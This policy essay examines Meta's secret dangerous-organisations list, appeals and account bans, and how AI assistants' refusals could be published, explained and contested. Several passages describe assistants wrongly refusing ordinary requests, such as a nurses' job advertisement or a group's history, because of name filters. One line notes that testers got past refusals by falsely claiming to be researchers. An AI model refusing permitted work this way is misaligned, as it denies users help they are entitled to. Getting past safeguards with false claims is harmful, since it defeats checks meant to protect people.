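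The company should set its own test for delisting without requiring the United States to act first. It can keep refusing a group's payments for as long as the law requires while relaxing the limits on what its assistant will write. Delisting shouldn't change how the assistant describes the group's history. A user who asks in 2026 about the Nusra Front's bombings should get the same account as before, with a note on when each authority listed and delisted the group.

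In Syria, the fall of Damascus would have triggered a review on 8 December 2024, and a suspension could have started by 10 December. Without the suspension, an assistant that presumed any request to recruit for HTS was harmful might have refused to write a job advertisement for nurses at the health ministry, because HTS now ran the government. With it, the assistant would have written the advertisement. A recruitment notice for the new army would have been a much harder case, and after the killings of March 2025 the conduct rule would have been a good reason to refuse it, whether or not HTS was still on the list.

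## Publishing the list, giving notice and hearing appeals

A company cannot keep a public record of changes to a secret list. Meta has kept its list secret despite almost six years of requests from the Oversight Board. Its users can therefore lose a post or an account because of a listing they could not check, and they may not know whether to challenge the listing or Meta's reading of what they wrote.

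### The requests to publish

In its January 2021 decision on the quotation wrongly attributed to Goebbels, the Oversight Board first asked Facebook to publish the whole list "or, at the very least, a list of examples". It noted that Facebook had apparently not even told the user which rule the post broke.

Facebook replied a month later that it first wanted to be sure publication would not help people evade its rules or endanger its employees, according to Meta's *Case on a Nazi quote*. It promised to link the policy to its past announcements about dangerous organisations, and said it needed more time to decide whether to publish examples or a wider list. The Oversight Board repeated the request that summer in the Öcalan decision, arguing that a public list would help users make their intentions clear.

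Meta eventually declined to publish the full list. In the case about the Sudanese paramilitaries, the Oversight Board asked in April 2024 only for links to the two American terrorist lists that Meta's policy already mentions. Meta agreed in June 2024, but in October 2025 the Board found that it had not added them. In March 2026, 21 months after agreeing, Meta still described the task as in progress and said it would add the links along with other changes to the policy. Secrecy can't be the reason for the delay, because the US government publishes both lists.

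Meta's policy page still had no full list in October 2026, though its examples include about ten names, among them al-Shabaab, the Ku Klux Klan and the Sinaloa cartel. This partly provides the list of examples the Board wanted in 2021. But almost anyone would guess that Meta bans the Ku Klux Klan. Users would have learned more from a single less obvious example, such as the Sudanese paramilitaries that Meta listed without an announcement.

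Meta also keeps a list of banned symbols. In *More Transparency Needed Over Banned Symbols Linked to Hate Groups*, the Oversight Board asked for a process for adding symbols and for regular audits to remove those that no longer meet published criteria. Meta is still assessing whether it can publish an explanation of how the list works. Meta reports that it has committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80 percent of the Board's 326 recommendations. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because Meta also explored the feasibility of publishing its main list before declining to do so.

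### Meta's reasons for secrecy

When the list leaked in 2021, Meta's Brian Fishman told The Intercept that the company kept it secret for security, to limit legal risks and to stop groups from getting around the rules. Meta had also argued that publishing the list would endanger its staff, but it gave The Intercept no information about any specific threat.

The danger to staff is plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2020 that Facebook's security team had warned that banning Bajrang Dal, a Hindu nationalist group in India, could lead to attacks on employees or offices. But a group with pages on Facebook finds out about a ban when the pages disappear, whether or not Meta publishes a list. Publication adds to the danger mainly when a listed group has no pages there. It adds almost nothing for the names that Meta copied from the US Treasury's list, because that list is public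 and Meta already states in its policy that it bans the people and groups named there.

Keeping the list secret does little to prevent evasion, because a banned group usually knows it is banned. The people who don't know are the journalists and ordinary users who want to discuss it. Meta has a better case for hiding the aliases and coded phrases its software looks for, since a group could read them and choose others. A company can publish the names of the groups and keep those search terms secret.

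Fishman did not specify the legal risks, but defamation is probably one. A living person whom Meta publicly called a terrorist could sue, while officials who make the same accusation usually have some legal protection. This risk is Meta's best argument against publishing its list, though it applies only to the names Meta chose itself. A company could reduce the risk by publishing its criteria and evidence with each name. A company that isn't confident enough to defend an entry in public should recheck it before restricting what millions of people may say.

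The Board has pointed out that governments publish their terrorist lists. They have good reason to, since people can't obey a ban on supporting a group if they don't know about the ban. Their example is only partly reassuring for Meta, because an official who signs a designation may have police protection that a Meta employee in a local sales office lacks.

The 2021 leak is a closer comparison because it made Meta's own list public. Meta is best placed to know whether anyone threatened its staff or groups changed their names afterward, and it could publish what it learned without identifying anybody. The leak was still an imperfect test, because the copy soon went out of date, so a group named in it could not be sure it was still listed. The Board's cases have since confirmed other listings one at a time.

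An AI company that keeps a voluntary list has less reason than Meta to hide it. If the list only adds a presumption to a conduct rule, the rule still applies to someone who reads the list and leaves the name out of a request. The company could publish every entry with its source, date and reason, and withhold an entry only when it has evidence of a specific threat. It should then publish the number of withheld entries, so outsiders can see whether that number is growing.

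### Four decisions a person might contest

A person may object to the listing itself, the match to a listed entity, the interpretation of the content or the penalty. On Meta's platforms, some of these objections are more likely to succeed than others.

| Decision | Who can appeal, and to whom | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| The listing | Meta's policy describes no procedure, even for the listed party | Meta may review the name if it chooses |
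| The match | The affected user, to Meta; then to the Board if it concerns a post, or to a dispute body in the EU | Meta restores the post or account |
| The reading of the content | The same as for a match | Meta restores the post, and the Board may recommend a clearer rule |
| The penalty | The affected user, to Meta or an EU dispute body; the Board reviews an account ban only if Meta refers it | Meta lifts the penalty or restores the account |

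Governments offer better appeals against being listed. A person or group on the UN's al-Qaida and Islamic State list can apply to an independent ombudsperson. If the ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless every member of the sanctions committee votes to keep it or one of them takes the matter to the Security Council. In Britain, a banned organisation can ask the Home Secretary to lift the ban and then appeal to a special tribunal. The People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, won such an appeal in 2007, and the ban ended the following year. The Board could only recommend that Meta remove a group from its list, because the Board's binding decisions cover particular posts and accounts.

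Meta's rules have made it risky to argue in public that a listing was wrong. Under the guidance The Intercept published, users could not say that they "stand behind" a listed person they believed did not belong on the list. A donor who defended a wrongly listed charity might have had the post removed and received a strike. The current rules are narrower but leave some of that risk.

A mistaken match should be the easiest error to correct, since a birth date or address may settle it. But the user first has to know about the match. Someone who shares a militant's name has no reason to send proof of identity if the notice says only that a post broke the rules on dangerous organisations.

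Notices can also cite the wrong rule. After a case about weapons in Sudan, the Board asked Meta to develop tools to correct them. Meta replied that such errors were rare and that it would not put more resources into the problem. The errors may be rare, but a user who is given the wrong reason will probably appeal on the wrong grounds. Meta has improved its notices in other areas. Turner (2026) writes in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the company now notifies nearly all users whose content it restricts under local law.

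The Board gives the most attention to disputes about what a post means, but its decisions can come too late to help. When it ordered Meta to restore the two Syrian posts, the war they described had been over for almost ten months. Meta's strikes expire after a year, so the severe strikes on the two users' accounts had also nearly expired.

### Bans on whole accounts

Users have complained to the Oversight Board about lost accounts since 2020, but its charter does not allow it to hear these complaints as appeals. It reviewed its first permanent ban only because Meta referred the case. That case, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers, whose posts included two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In June the Board upheld the ban but criticised how Meta handles bans in general.

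Meta had restricted the account ten times before banning it, including seven times for 30 days, but each restriction only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. Only accounts with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, so many users face no meaningful penalty between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta also contradicts itself about when a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days, giving the threshold as five strikes on one page and ten on another.

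The Board received more than 750 valid public comments on the case. Many people wrote that Meta had banned them without an explanation they could understand, that they had no way to appeal, or that they could not download their own content. Some said they had opened new accounts to pay for Meta's customer support, and that Meta banned those too, for evading the first ban. The commenters chose to write in and nobody verified their claims, so the comments do not show how often Meta bans someone by mistake, but they are better evidence that its appeals process fails some of the people who try to use it.

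Meta acted on the threats only after the journalist complained to employees she happened to know. The Board said that someone without such contacts would have had "no recourse". A fair procedure has to serve people whom a company failed to protect as well as those it punished.

The Board responded with principles for the whole industry. It said companies should publish the thresholds for each penalty, tell users which rule they broke in a language they understand, and disclose whether a government or an automated system was involved. People who lose an account should still be able to see the reasons for the ban and explain in writing why they think it was wrong. These are not formal recommendations because the case was a pilot. Perez (2026) reports in *Meta’s Oversight Board says account bans lack due process, transparency* that the Board expects to issue some in later cases and has funding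 through 2028.

One of those cases will test a ban based on the entity list. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), published on 2 December, describes an Instagram account that Meta disabled in February. The account had posted nothing except its profile picture, a photograph of Horia Sima, a leader of the Romanian fascist Iron Guard, saluting beside Romania's wartime dictator, Ion Antonescu. An image of the Guard's founder hung behind them. The announcement discloses that Meta has listed the Guard as a hate organisation. The account's name contained a racial slur and a reference to Jewish people, and its description included two lightning bolts, which resemble the emblem of the SS.

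Two users had reported the account for hateful conduct. A human reviewer decided that the picture broke the policy on dangerous organisations, and Meta removed it, issued a severe strike and disabled the account. Meta argues that a profile picture shows what an account is for, so this one signalled support for the Iron Guard. The user did not appeal, and Meta itself referred the case.

That name makes the ban easy to defend, and Meta could have relied on the slur without using the list. The photograph alone would be a harder case. A teacher who runs a page on Romanian history might choose the same picture, and a profile picture has no caption to explain why. The teacher could dispute Meta's reading of the picture, or accept that it was a poor choice and argue that Meta should have asked for a new one before banning the account. The Board has invited comments on how much context and discretion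 should matter but has not yet ruled.

### How many appeals get an outside hearing

The Oversight Board hears very few of the appeals it receives. In 2023, users sent it almost 400,000 appeals and it published 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. Many of these were what the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* calls summary decisions, which are short decisions on posts that Meta restored after the Board chose the case. The Board overturns Meta in most of the cases it picks.

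Under the Digital Services Act, users in the European Union can also take a dispute about a post or an account to a certified body outside the company. The platform must cooperate in good faith but does not have to accept the result. According to Meta, the Board's trust created one of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, which takes disputes about Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

According to the European Commission, outside dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed. In the same six months, EU users sent Meta about 141,000 complaints about removals under its Dangerous Organizations and Individuals policy. Outside review is valuable to the few people who get it and may pressure Meta to improve its rules. But nearly everyone else gets only Meta's own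 review, so an AI company should put most of its effort into making its first review good.

### Contesting an assistant's refusal

The quickest way to contest an assistant's refusal is to explain the purpose of the request and ask again. Platform moderators seldom give users that chance before removing a post. But a false explanation can also work, as Tech Against Terrorism found when its testers claimed to be researchers, and even a true explanation does not help if a name filter caused the refusal.

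Anthropic invites users to report answers that seem inaccurate, biased or harmful, by email or with a thumbs-down button. Users might be able to report a wrongful refusal as biased, but the policy does not guarantee a reply. This feedback helps the company more than the user. If many people report refusals about the same Kurdish party, Anthropic may discover a fault, but a student with an essay due the next day would still have no answer.

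Anthropic may warn users who seem to have broken its rules, slow or limit their access, or suspend or end it. These penalties include more intermediate steps than Meta uses on Instagram. Anthropic and OpenAI both let people ask for a review of a disabled account, but this does not help someone with an open account whose question the assistant keeps refusing.

A verified-access programme lets approved users do work that the usual safeguards would block. Anthropic names two, for cybersecurity and the life sciences, but none for people who study extremism. A programme for them could help a researcher who needs realistic recruitment posts to train a detector. It would be the wrong remedy for most mistaken refusals, because nobody should need a university's backing to get a history of Hezbollah. It would also favour established institutions over freelance reporters, including those who live where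 the listed groups operate.

European law probably does not fill the gap. The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to reasons, an internal complaint and outside review, but these rights do not cover search engines, and ChatGPT counts as one. Meta's Oversight Board has no power over refusals by other companies' assistants. *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the Board has called on AI companies to be more transparent.

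People who do not use the assistant have the least protection. If a wrong entry leads an assistant to tell donors that a relief fund finances terrorism, the fund may lose money for months without learning why. A man who shares a militant's name may not know that the assistant refuses to write about him. Neither can dispute the answer in a conversation or appeal a decision about an account, and a feedback button inside the product does not help someone who has never seen the answer.

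An AI company could offer a public complaint form to anyone its list affects, whether or not they have an account. The form should ask whether the complaint concerns the listing or a mistaken match, because different people need to check each. Someone other than the person who approved the entry should decide the complaint and give written reasons, perhaps within 30 days. If the entry comes from a sanctions list that binds the company, the company cannot ignore it, but it can explain how to apply to the government for removal and reconsider any restrictions it added itself. The assistant should also help an independent user argue that a listing is wrong, or it will repeat Meta's mistake of restricting criticism of the list.

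### What a refusal should tell the user

A useful notice gives the user enough information to decide whether to appeal and what to say. The information needed depends on the rule.

| Reason for the refusal | What the notice should include | What the user can then contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entity rule | The matched name, the list it came from and the date of the listing | The listing or the match |
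| Conduct rule | The clause, the part of the request it covers and the help that is still available | The reading of the request |
| Hybrid rule | The name, the act and the difference the listing made | The listing, the match or the reading |
| Legal duty | The law, the country and whether it restricts the account or the answer | The company's reading of the law, or the listing with the government that made it |

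If an entity list is secret, the company cannot tell a user which name matched without revealing part of the list, which is a strong practical reason to publish it. Under a conduct rule, the company has nothing comparable to hide, but its notices can easily become too vague. "This may violate our policies" leaves the user unsure what the problem is. If the assistant instead says that it will not write a fundraising appeal for an armed group but can explain how the group raises money, the user can accept the alternative or correct a mistake, for example by explaining that the group is actually a hospital.

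Under a hybrid rule, the notice might read: "The United States lists this fund as a financier of Hamas, so I can't help you donate to it. I can explain the listing and what other authorities have found." A donor who knows of a more recent court ruling can cite it in reply, and someone who meant a different fund with a similar name can say so.

The notice should not accuse anyone. Anthropic's policy states that a blocked answer does not by itself mean the user broke a rule, but few people will look that up after a refusal, so the assistant could tell them at the time. If the company records a violation, it should tell the user separately and explain what happens after the next one.

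Some details should stay out of the notice. When a user asks for help building a bomb, the assistant can say that it does not give instructions for weapons and leave out which words triggered the refusal. When it refuses a translation, it should be more specific, because the user needs to know what went wrong and the explanation reveals nothing dangerous.

A partial answer needs a notice too. If an assistant summarises a manifesto and omits the section on how to join the group, it can tell the reader in one sentence that something is missing and why.
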